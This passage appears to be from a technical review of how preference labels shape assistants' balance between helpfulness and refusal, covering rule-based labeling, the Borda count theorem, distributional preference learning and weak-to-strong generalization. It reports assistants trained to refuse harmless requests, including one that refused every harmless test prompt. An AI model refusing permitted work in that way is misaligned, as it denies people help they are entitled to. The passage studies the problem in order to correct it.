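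Data proportions also matter when the assistant is trained against a finished reward model. Bai and colleagues partly corrected their assistants' overcaution by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts at that stage. In experiments by Mu and colleagues, changing the ratio between requests the assistant should refuse and requests it should answer likewise shifted the tradeoff between safety and over-refusal.

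A small share of safety data can have a large effect. When Mu and colleagues first trained their human-data model, safety comparisons made up 1% of the reward model's data, and the assistant refused every harmless request in their test. This happened because the annotators' comparisons included a refusal among the bad responses for only a third of the harmless prompts. Across the safety data, refusals therefore appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, and the reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers. After the researchers made sure every harmless prompt had a refusal among its bad responses, the retrained assistant answered most harmless requests.

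### Discarded pairs and a study of recorded labels

Labeling procedures often discard pairs, for example when the two responses tie or the labeler gives no usable verdict. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) records every step from judgment to label, which makes the effects of discarding pairs visible.

In their procedure, Llama 3.3 70B fills in a form about each request and response. The form gives the topic and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the request asks for a specific method and whether the response is mainly a refusal. Eight fixed rules turn the form into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

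1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

The response with the better verdict wins. If the verdicts tie, or no rule applies to one of the responses, the pair produces no label.

In the gas example, the rules treat chemistry as a sensitive topic and a request for a recipe as a request for a method. Any substantive reply that isn't mainly a refusal therefore counts as harmful compliance, whether it gives the recipe or only explains what not to mix. The advice on what not to mix loses to a flat refusal and ties with the recipe, and the procedure discards ties. It also discards the pair of a flat refusal and a refusal that adds some useful safety information, because those tie too. A student therefore can't learn from the resulting labels to prefer the safe middle reply.

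The original question about which chemicals make a dangerous gas may get no label. If the form marks it as a general question without an educational, historical or fictional purpose, no rule covers either an answer or a refusal.

A finer scale would keep some of these distinctions. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-level scale of refusal severity. A partial refusal that offers a safe alternative is level 2, a standard refusal is level 3, and a reply that moralizes or refuses even safe related requests is level 5.

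Selection also reduced the share of data from collections of harmful requests. Lyu and Rahmani began with 3,020 prompts, a third of them from these collections. They kept only prompts for which both the rules and a second labeling method could rank a pair, and sampled from those. After they removed 11 ties and 5 pairs that no rule covered, 465 pairs remained, only 16% of them from the harmful collections. An answer ranked above an unjustified refusal in 373 pairs, a justified refusal ranked above a harmful answer in 90, and a partial answer ranked above an unjustified refusal in the other two.

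Errors on the form can also shift the balance. The labeler marked 73 of 200 requests as asking for step-by-step instructions, while six people who checked its work marked only 30. On a sensitive topic, this mistake makes a helpful answer count as harmful compliance. The labeler also failed to fill in the form for 8 of the 22 harmful requests about self-harm and wrote a refusal or a message of support instead. A cautious labeler that does this often would remove pairs about harm from the training data, which could leave the student with few examples of when to refuse.

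Lyu and Rahmani then trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the 465 pairs with DPO, using five random seeds. On average, the trained models refused 40.82% of the 1,319 harmless requests in OR-Bench's hard set and 84.98% of its 655 toxic ones. So R is 0.59 and S is 0.85, which gives a K of about 2.1 and a lean of about 1.4. Refusal rates differed by less than a percentage point between seeds on both tests. The refusal counts come from phrase matching, which can overcount or undercount.

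The students leaned toward caution even though four in five labels favored answering, but the labels may not have caused this. The Gemma model's developer had already trained it as an assistant, and the study does not report how often it refused before the new training. The new training could have increased its caution, reduced it or barely changed it.

A second experiment gives better evidence about the labels, because both groups of students start from the same model and train on the same responses. For 443 of the pairs, Lyu and Rahmani compared the rule-based labels with labels from the same Llama model prompted directly as a judge. The judge was given a one-sentence description of each rule and assigned each response one of the five verdicts. It reversed 93 of the rule-based labels. The rules favored a refusal in 84 pairs, compared with only 11 for the judge.

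The ranking produced most of the judge's preference for answers. In 295 pairs, the judge called the answer helpful and the refusal justified, and the answer won because helpful compliance ranks one place higher. Swapping those two places would reverse all 295 labels, and the judge's labels would then favor refusals in 306 pairs instead of 11. The rule-based labels would not change, because none of their pairs has both a helpful answer and a justified refusal.

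| Labels | Pairs favoring a refusal | R | S | K | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 84 of 443 | 0.595 | 0.850 | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| Judge | 11 of 443 | 0.544 | 0.848 | 1.89 | 1.54 |

The judge's labels favored answers more often than the rule-based labels did, yet students trained on them refused 5.1 percentage points more of the harmless requests (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5). Refusal rates for toxic requests did not differ detectably. The change in labels therefore affected the balance, but in the opposite direction from what counting the labels that favor an answer would have predicted. One possible reason is that the rule-based labels contain more examples of refusals winning on harmful requests and of refusals losing on harmless ones. These examples could help a student tell the two kinds of request apart, which would fit the slightly higher K of the student trained on rule-based labels,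 but the study does not test this explanation.

The labeler in this study was also much larger than the student (70 billion parameters versus 12 billion). The study shows that labeling the same responses differently can change a student's balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it did not test how a strong student responds to a weaker model's labels.

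## What a single score learns from blended judgments

A weighted sum applies one formula to every pair, but many sets of labels were not produced by a single formula. A dataset may combine labels made under two instructions, or a small model may label one pair by usefulness and the next by danger. The student then has to fit one score to judgments based on two criteria.

The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 10, for three replies to the request for a gas recipe. A higher harmlessness score means a safer reply.

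| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 60% helpfulness + 40% harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Safe partial answer | 5 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Full compliance | 10 | 0 | 6 |

If a labeler always uses the formula in the last column and its choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with these totals, it picks the partial answer over full compliance 65% of the time and over the refusal 93% of the time. A reward model can work back from such percentages to the totals. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bradley–Terry comparisons determine a consistent score up to an added constant. With enough replies that mix the two goals differently, a reward model could in principle recover the formula too. The student would still inherit the labeler's weights, whether or not they are good.

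Suppose the labeler judges 60% of pairs purely by helpfulness and 40% purely by harmlessness, without recording which criterion it used. The criterion is then a hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects a label but is missing from the learning model's input. An annotator's identity or mood can also be a hidden context. Among these three replies, the more helpful one in each pair is also the more harmful, so it wins 60% of the time. These percentages don't show that the partial answer is almost as safe as a refusal.

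### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what a reward model learns from such a switching labeler. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which reply $a$ beats reply $b$, taken over all hidden contexts. The Borda count of $a$, written $\text{BC}(a)$, is its average chance of beating another reply. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking. The theorem states that the fitted score $\hat r$ ranks replies by Borda count:

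$$\hat r(a) > \hat r(b) \iff \text{BC}(a) > \text{BC}(b)$$

It assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score that can take any value for any reply.

A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives a short proof. When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, a small change to one reply's score cannot reduce it further. This requires the reply's predicted average win rate to equal its actual one:

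$$\text{BC}(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big)$$

(Here each reply also counts as tying with itself, which doesn't change the order.) The right-hand side rises with $\hat r(a)$, so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

In the example, full compliance ranks first because it beats the other replies 60% of the time on average. The partial answer averages 50%, beating the refusal 60% of the time and full compliance 40% of the time, and the refusal averages 40%. Expected utility, the average of a reply's scores across the hidden contexts, would rank the partial answer first, with 6.6 against 6 for full compliance and 4 for the refusal.

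The share of pairs judged by helpfulness varies across the next table. Each cell with three numbers lists those for the refusal, the partial answer and full compliance, in that order.

| Share judged by helpfulness | Borda counts | Ranked first | Expected utilities | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | Refusal | 6.0, 7.4, 4.0 | Partial answer |
| 49% | 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | Refusal | 5.1, 7.0, 4.9 | Partial answer |
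| 51% | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | Compliance | 4.9, 7.0, 5.1 | Partial answer |
| 60% | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | Compliance | 4.0, 6.6, 6.0 | Partial answer |
| 70% | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | Compliance | 3.0, 6.2, 7.0 | Compliance |

As the share crosses 50%, the top-ranked reply switches from refusal to full compliance. The partial answer never ranks first, although by expected utility it should for any share between about 17% and 64%.

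The trained assistant changes less abruptly than the ranking, because the scores are close together when the share is near 50%. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give each reply and developers train it with a KL penalty of strength 0.1, it would comply 25% of the time when the share is 49%, 43% when it is 51%, and 93% when it is 60%. A weaker penalty makes the change steeper.

### When the ranking matches expected utility

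Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and expected utility rank replies in the same order if the hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to each reply, and the distribution of that variation meets a mild condition. Ordinary carelessness might come close to this. Switching between helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't, because it affects replies differently. In the example, it moves the refusal and full compliance by ten points in opposite directions and the partial answer by only four.

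The two rules differ because the Borda count uses only a reply's rank on each criterion. The partial answer's harmlessness score of 9 counts as second place out of three, and a score of 1 would count the same. Large differences therefore get too little weight. This is a particular problem for harm, where one very bad reply can matter more than many slightly unhelpful ones.

No other way of fitting a score to these comparisons can always recover expected utility. If the partial answer is replaced with a poor one that scores 1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the new answer still comes second under each criterion, so every win rate stays the same. But its expected utility at a 60% share is 1 instead of 6.6, so compliance should now rank first. Any method that uses only the comparisons must rank both versions the same way, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues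 prove the general result with a similar pair of cases.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) concludes from a related result that developers should also collect ratings of how much better one response is than another. Such ratings would distinguish the good partial answer from the feeble one. But they would have to put helpfulness and harmlessness on a common scale, and someone would still have to choose the weights. A 60% share might only reflect which data were cheaper to collect, in which case there is no particular reason to treat expected utility at that share as the right target.

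### How the set of replies changes the result

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable compromises, which seems to contradict the example. The compromise gets only an average rank there because the two criteria rank the three replies in exactly opposite orders.

Adding a clumsier partial answer, which scores 3 for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness, raises the good partial answer's Borda count to 0.67, because the good one beats the clumsy one under both criteria. Full compliance stays at 0.6. The good partial answer now ranks first whenever the share judged by helpfulness is between one third and two thirds. Adding a clumsy compliant reply would have helped full compliance instead.

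An experimenter can therefore help a safe middle reply by including worse versions of it in the comparisons. Scores can also change unintentionally. A language model often generates several near-copies of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies can change the scores of other replies. One published remedy gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, but it requires choosing how to measure resemblance.

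How often each reply appears in comparisons also matters, even with unlimited data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in public opinion surveys. For 306 of them, changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top choice.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training does not help. If the labeler judges each pair many times and keeps only the majority verdict, win rates of 51% and 60% both become a label that always favors compliance. The replies are then ranked by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. Full compliance wins all of its contests, even when the clumsy partial answer is present. Soft labels, which keep the 60%, would have let the good partial answer win.

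### The HH-RLHF case study

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested blended judgments by combining the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. The two parts contain different kinds of prompts, so a model could infer from the prompt which criterion had been used to judge a pair. To remove this clue, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite criterion.

They then trained reward models based on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them in two ways. The first test used 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into harmful behavior. The second measured how often the reward models agreed with crowdworkers about which response was more helpful.

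| Training labels | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful response about seven times as often as the harmlessness-only model. Blending the labels caused this increase, but the result doesn't show that Borda count was the reason, because nobody knows the true utilities of these responses. A synthetic test in the same paper gives clearer evidence because its utilities were known. In that test, the learned scores closely followed the Borda counts and departed from expected utility.

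A stronger student does not remove this effect, because its input lacks the necessary information. The theorem already covers an ideal student with unlimited data and no limit on what its score can represent. A stronger student can make better use of clues that are present, such as the difference in prompts that the researchers had to remove. Without such clues, its pretraining might still incline it toward safe partial answers, but it would not learn that preference from the blended labels, which could work against it.

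### Distributional preference learning

Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose as a partial remedy, replaces each reply's single score with a distribution of possible scores. A wide distribution suggests that the hidden context matters a great deal for that reply. The paper tests two versions. The categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. The mean-and-variance version gives each reply a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts the chance that $a$ beats $b$ as

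$$p(a,b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, as in Bradley–Terry fitting.

A diagnostic called $r^2$ estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the replies themselves:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within replies}}$$

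A low $r^2$ suggests a hidden context. In the worked example, the true utilities would give an $r^2$ of only 0.07 at a 60% share, because the switch in criterion accounts for nearly all the variation. On HH-RLHF, the mean-and-variance models had values of 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical models had values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The combined labels gave the lowest value in both versions, but 0.53 came from combined labels in one and from harmlessness labels alone in the other, so an experimenter needs a comparison model of the same version, trained on labels known to use one criterion.

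The distributions also allow a more cautious score. Instead of ranking replies by their means, a developer can rank them by the 0.01 quantile, a value that the score has only a 1% chance of falling below. For the combined labels, the results were:

| Reward model | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
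| Mean-and-variance DPL, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from the cautious score, since ranking by the mean was worse than using an ordinary reward model. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on tools for cutting down a stop sign. A DPL model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal but a wider distribution, so the refusal had the better cautious score. The best DPL result was still well above the 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness. The helpfulness test did not compare answers with refusals of harmless requests, so it cannot show whether the cautious score increased over-refusal.

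The cautious score would rank safe partial help highest if the distributions were correct. In the worked example, the 0.01 quantiles are 0 for the refusal, 5 for the partial answer and 0 for compliance. But comparisons do not fully determine the distributions. A mean-and-variance model can come arbitrarily close to the example's 60% win rates by giving the refusal a wide distribution and the other replies narrow ones, and the cautious score then ranks compliance first. The model can fit equally well by giving compliance the wide distribution instead, and the score then ranks compliance last. A model trained on thousands of different prompts has more information, but its success on HH-RLHF may not carry over to other data.

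Fang and colleagues point out a more general gap in what comparisons can determine. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. Neither change affects $r^2$ or the order of the cautious scores, but this ambiguity rules out a fixed cutoff, such as rejecting any reply whose cautious score is below zero. To fix this, the researchers add two labels per reply, which state whether it exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. These anchor labels are enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation. In tests on four datasets with divided preferences, the method improved both the reward models and the assistants trained with them. The anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the weak labeler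 would probably have to provide them, and they would include any errors it makes about absolute quality.

### DPO and other training methods

In theory, DPO behaves the same way as a reward model. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the factor by which DPO multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply follows the Borda ranking. In the worked example, DPO would therefore increase the probability of full compliance by the largest factor. Full compliance could still be rare afterwards if the starting model almost never complied.

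Real models can depart from this result because they can't adjust each reply independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an artificial example with three replies and an assistant that has one adjustable parameter. DPO gave the best reply the highest probability (0.48) when all pairs appeared equally often, but the lowest (0.21) when one pair appeared ten times as often as each of the others. The example used a single reward function to rank the replies, so this reversal can happen without a hidden context. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also concludes that DPO and RLHF can produce very different assistants, depending on the data.

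Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility these methods can lose when judges have different preferences. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's, in the worst case. In the worked example, this ratio is 1.4 just above a 50% share, where the partial answer has an average utility of 7 and compliance has 5, and it is 1.1 at 60%. If each judge contributes only one comparison, every method has some distortion, even with unlimited data.

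Nash learning from human feedback has the lowest worst-case distortion in their analysis. It trains an assistant to do well in direct comparisons against any alternative assistant, without first fitting a score. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad when judges' choices closely follow their utilities, and it can be exponentially worse when the assistant must also stay close to its starting model. Nash learning would still not restore the partial answer in the worked example, because full compliance beats each of the other replies 60% of the time and is therefore the best choice against any opponent when there is no KL penalty.

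### Standards that both criteria share

Blending is much less likely to override a rule that applies under every criterion. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) proves that if all judges rank every safe option above every unsafe one, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will do the same. If the labeler ranks full compliance, the gas recipe, last even when it judges by helpfulness, the Borda counts at a 60% helpfulness share become 0.7 for the refusal, 0.8 for the partial answer and 0 for full compliance. The share then determines only which of the two safe replies ranks higher.

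Lin and Brown also trained reward models on simulated movement tasks in which one group of judges supplied ten times as much data as the others. The models scored safe behavior above unsafe behavior, as the theorem predicts, but gave too much reward to the majority's preferred speed or direction. A further theorem gives a share of the data above which the learned ranking is certain to match one group's ranking. That share is two thirds for the three replies in the worked example, but the match actually begins at one half because the two criteria rank the replies in opposite orders.

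The protection for shared rules also assumes a score that can take any value. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that more restricted reward models can rank two replies in the wrong order even when every judge agrees on which is better. This can happen because the same parameters also have to fit many other comparisons. The proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are in large networks.

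### Extra labels that reveal a hidden criterion

Recording the criterion with each label prevents the problem. When nobody recorded it, one can sometimes tell from repeated labels that judges used different criteria. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that a 60% win rate can arise from lasting disagreement, random choice, or judges who had no preference but had to pick a reply. These explanations cannot be told apart if the labels are anonymous.

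Suppose each of many judges always uses the same criterion, and 60% of them use helpfulness. Two labels for the same pair of replies then conflict 48% of the time if they come from different judges, but never if they come from the same judge. If every judge instead chooses at random, with a 60% chance of picking the more helpful reply, both rates are 48%. The gap between the rates therefore measures lasting disagreement between judges. Letting judges abstain shows how often they have no preference. Comparing these rates would not work for a single weak model that picks a criterion afresh for every comparison, because its repeated labels would look like random choice.

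Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to correct DPO approximately. With much richer data, in which every type of judge labels every pair, an exact method exists. But it learns only from pairs on which all the types agree, and they prove that no loss of the same general form can also use the disagreements. This would severely limit what the method could learn from the switching labeler, because in every pair in the three-reply example, the more helpful reply is also the more harmful one.

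In a test on HH-RLHF conversations, Shirali and colleagues replaced the original labels with those of three simulated users who preferred long, short and medium-length text. With anonymous labels, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B agreed with the users' average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and a DPO-trained model agreed on 67.4%. Training on labels that all three users agreed on raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. The researchers got those labels by repeatedly sampling the users' noisy choices until all three matched. A weak labeler that applies each criterion without randomness would never produce a match on a pair where the criteria conflict.

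## Which of the labeler's errors the student copies

The ideal student in the Borda count theorem would reproduce its labeler's mistakes. Real students can do better than their labelers because they fit some patterns much more easily than others. They tend to copy the errors they can represent easily and average out the rest.

### The misfit–gain identity

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into a theorem. Their student predicts a number, such as how harmful a request is. Write $f$ for the true numbers, $w$ for the labeler's and $s$ for the student's after training on $w$. Let $d(a,b)$ be the average squared difference between two sets of numbers. Then

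$$d(s,f) \le d(w,f) - d(s,w)$$

The last term is the misfit, the disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the labels as closely as it can. The student's error is lower than the labeler's by at least this amount. If the student can learn any weighted sum of a fixed set of features, and nothing else, the difference is exactly the misfit.

Suppose such a student can represent the true harm scores and can also add a constant to all of them. Two hypothetical labelers each overstate the harm of every request by a fixed amount. Each also makes a scattered error, which raises the scores of a random half of the requests and lowers the rest. None of the student's features match the scattered error.

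| | Labeler A | Labeler B |
|---|---|---|
| Overstatement on every request | 1 | 2 |
| Scattered error, up or down | 2 | 1 |
| Labeler's squared error | 5 | 5 |
| Misfit | 4 | 1 |
| Student's squared error | 1 | 4 |

The labelers are equally accurate, but the student of labeler A ends up much better. It copies the overstatement in full but can't follow the scatter, which becomes the misfit. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a similar example in which weak labelers with the same average error of 5 lead to student errors of 3 and 6.

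The proof is geometric and represents each possible set of predictions as a point. Training moves the student to the point within its reach that is closest to the labeler. If the points within reach form a flat surface that contains the truth, the lines from the student to the labeler and to the truth meet at a right angle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the equality. If they form a convex region instead, the angle is at least a right angle, which gives the inequality.

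The theorem therefore needs three assumptions. The truth must be a function the student can learn. The set of functions the student can learn must be convex, meaning that a blend of any two is also in the set. And the student must find the exact best fit, with unlimited data. Convexity holds when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network, but it can fail when training adjusts the whole network. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version, with some extra error terms, for limited data and a truth the student can only closely approximate. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification.

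If the truth is out of reach, misfit is a poor guide to improvement. Li and Cai describe two possible truths that are consistent with the same labeler, student and unlabeled data, and the misfit is 1 in both cases. Under one truth, the student's error is 3 lower than the labeler's. Under the other, it is 1 higher, because the student failed to learn something the labeler had right. So a student's disagreement with a cautious labeler doesn't by itself show that the student has improved.

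### Overfitting to weak labels

On this account, a student flexible enough to represent all of the labeler's errors has no misfit and gains nothing over the labeler. Long training can also remove the gain. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a broad family of losses, that the student's error differs from the labeler's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, so as training drives the disagreement toward zero, the student's error approaches the labeler's.

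Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in their reward-modeling experiments. When the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the first pass through the data ended. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, and by about 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that peak requires gold labels. In an extreme test, they included the labeler's label in each prompt, so that the student could fit the labels by repeating it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

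Yet in the ordinary setup, larger students agreed with the labeler's errors less often than smaller students did. Large models seem to have difficulty imitating small models' mistakes, at least with limited data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other theoretical explanations for why copying is limited, based on the student's greater capacity, regularization (penalties that favor simpler solutions) and early stopping.

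### Forward and reverse KL

The choice of loss also affects what the student copies. Standard training on soft labels minimizes the forward KL divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[w\,\|\,s]$, which penalizes the student for giving a low probability to anything the labeler gives a high probability. Reverse KL, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[s\,\|\,w]$, instead penalizes high student probabilities where the labeler's are low. The direction matters only when the student can't match the labeler exactly, because a student that can will do so under either loss.

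Suppose two requests look identical to the student, but the labeler prefers a refusal with probability 0.99 for one and 0.20 for the other. The student must give both the same probability. Forward KL is smallest at the average of the two probabilities, about 0.60. Reverse KL is smallest at the average of their logits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.83, so it gives the confident label more influence.

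Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue that this suits weak labels, because a labeler's confident predictions are usually its most reliable ones. They prove a counterpart of the misfit–gain inequality for reverse KL, again assuming convexity and a truth within reach:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[f\,\|\,s] \le \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[f\,\|\,w] - \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[s\,\|\,w]$$

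In their experiments, reverse KL beat forward KL in most settings and was more robust to noisy labels, but the gains can be small. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2 to label data for a 14-billion-parameter student, and switching to reverse KL raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 points on three benchmarks.

*ErrOPD* (2026) tests the difference with a planted error. A teacher model wrote a made-up ID for the seventh item of a list in 18.5% of its samples. After brief training with forward KL, the student put an ID that was not in the input at that position 12.3% of the time, though it never reproduced the teacher's complete made-up ID. With reverse KL, the student never put an ID there that was not in the input. Reverse KL seems well suited to removing an error that the labeler makes only occasionally. A cautious labeler's preference for refusals could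 instead be a frequent and confident error, and the calculation above suggests that reverse KL would then strengthen it.

### Tests of systematic and random error

Burns and colleagues directly compared kinds of labeling error on a set of science questions. They trained simple classifiers on features from one of their language models, giving the weak labeler only some of the features and the student all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the labeler exactly, and it was barely more accurate than the labeler. They then trained the student on correct labels, flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the weak labeler's, and the student did much better than these labels. When they added random flips to the weak labeler's own labels, the student recovered roughly the accuracy the labeler had without the flips, because it removed the noise but kept the labeler's own errors.

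They also flipped the labels of the longest prompts on ordinary language benchmarks. Students learned this simple rule much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes.

Random errors still do some harm. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that evenly spread noise leaves the most probable label in place but flattens the probabilities. If 20% of labels flip, a probability of 90% becomes 74%. If R and S were both 90% in the original labels, a student that answered or refused with the flattened probabilities would have a K of 2.1 instead of 4.4. A student that always chose the more likely response would avoid this loss.

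Reward models show the same flattening. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained them on HH-RLHF with a growing share of randomly swapped labels. The average score gap between better and worse replies halved when the share reached 16% for one model and 33% for a larger one. When half of the labels were swapped and they carried no information, the scores tracked reply length more closely than before, so a simple pattern can replace the real signal when it disappears.

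Random errors can also push the student in one direction. Suppose the labeler never misses a harmful request but marks a random 30% of harmless ones for refusal. If the chance that a request is harmful is $h$, the chance that its label is "refuse" is $h + 0.3(1-h)$. This passes 50% when $h$ is about 29%, so a student that follows the more likely label will refuse anything with more than about a 29% chance of being harmful. It still ranks requests correctly by how likely they are to be harmful. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) shows more generally that this kind of noise changes only the best classifier's threshold, so the balance changes in lean with little or no change in K. The effect of the errors therefore depends on whether they cancel out among requests that look alike to the student.

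*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and found that a systematic shift in the grades barely affected their accuracy, while random noise lowered it gradually. This still fits the picture above, because accuracy here measures whether a model ranks replies correctly, and a shift can leave rankings intact. The result doesn't show how the shift would affect an assistant's readiness to refuse.

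### What this suggests about the balance

A general lean toward refusal is about as simple as a labeling error can be, because it points the same way for many requests and a crude feature, such as an apology at the start of a reply, is enough to represent it. Theory therefore suggests that a strong student will copy it. A labeler's scattered misjudgments of single requests should mostly cancel out, provided they go in both directions. The student would then be better than its labeler at telling which requests to refuse, but would have a similar lean toward refusal. An error of intermediate size, such as refusing every question that mentions chemicals, is also easy to represent, so the student would probably copy that too.

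This is an inference, because none of the experiments on label error above measured R and S, and the theorems concern predictions rather than an assistant's replies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that reward models will learn a bias from human raters if it consistently favors certain replies, but it also relies on results from other kinds of training.

The closest evidence comes from distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher's written responses. Tang and Yen (*Imprinting*, 2026) trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 22 scenarios, one copy toward accepting harm and the other toward avoiding it. Both copies then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and smaller students learned from their correct answers. Tang and Yen tested the students on scenarios in which an agent can reach its goal only by risking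 harm to people. One student avoided the harm 59% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31% of the time after learning from the other.

Students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less willing to act when only property was at risk. Tang and Yen therefore interpret the change as a trade-off rather than a pure gain in safety. The students picked up a broad disposition from data that had nothing to do with safety. But the teachers were larger than the students, the effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and two tests of refusing harmful requests showed no consistent difference.

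*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) likewise found that a teacher's broad properties can carry over to a student trained on its text, while a habit of refusing only when a rare trigger appears mostly does not. But a broad property doesn't always carry over, even when it is extreme. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, and its students did not pick up the habit. That method deliberately localizes what the student learns from the teacher, so ordinary training on all of a labeler's judgments may turn out differently.

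### Du and colleagues' equations for a teacher's effect

The misfit theorem leaves out the student's starting point. Li and Cai note that a nonzero starting point adds an offset that their analysis would have to treat separately. A strong student that has already learned to answer or refuse has a nonzero starting point, and Du and colleagues offer a way to include it.

Their two-state model of refusal has an extension for distillation. It adds a term that makes a student's response more probable when it agrees with the teacher's. The strength of this term is the coupling, $\gamma$. Let $m(x)$ be the labeler's probability of answering a request of type $x$ minus its probability of refusing. Averaging over the labeler's responses leaves a single push on the student,

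$$B(x) = 2\,\text{artanh}\big(m(x)\tanh\gamma\big)$$

which adds to the student's log odds of answering. The new rates are

$$\text{logit}(R') = \text{logit}(R) + B(\text{harmless}), \qquad \text{logit}(S') = \text{logit}(S) - B(\text{harmful})$$

In one example, a cautious labeler has R = 0.70 and S = 0.95, the student starts at R = 0.90 and S = 0.50, and the coupling is 1.

1. For harmless requests, $m$ is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. For harmful ones, it is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90.
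2. Since $\tanh 1$ is 0.762, the pushes are 0.63 and −1.68.
3. The student's logit(R) rises from 2.20 to 2.83, which makes R 0.94.
4. Its logit(S) rises from 0 to 1.68, which makes S 0.84.

| Model | R | S | K | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 0.70 | 0.95 | 3.79 | 2.10 |
| Student before training | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| Student, coupling 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 3.46 | −1.69 |
| Student, coupling 1 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 4.51 | −1.15 |
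| Student, unlimited coupling | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.99 | −0.10 |

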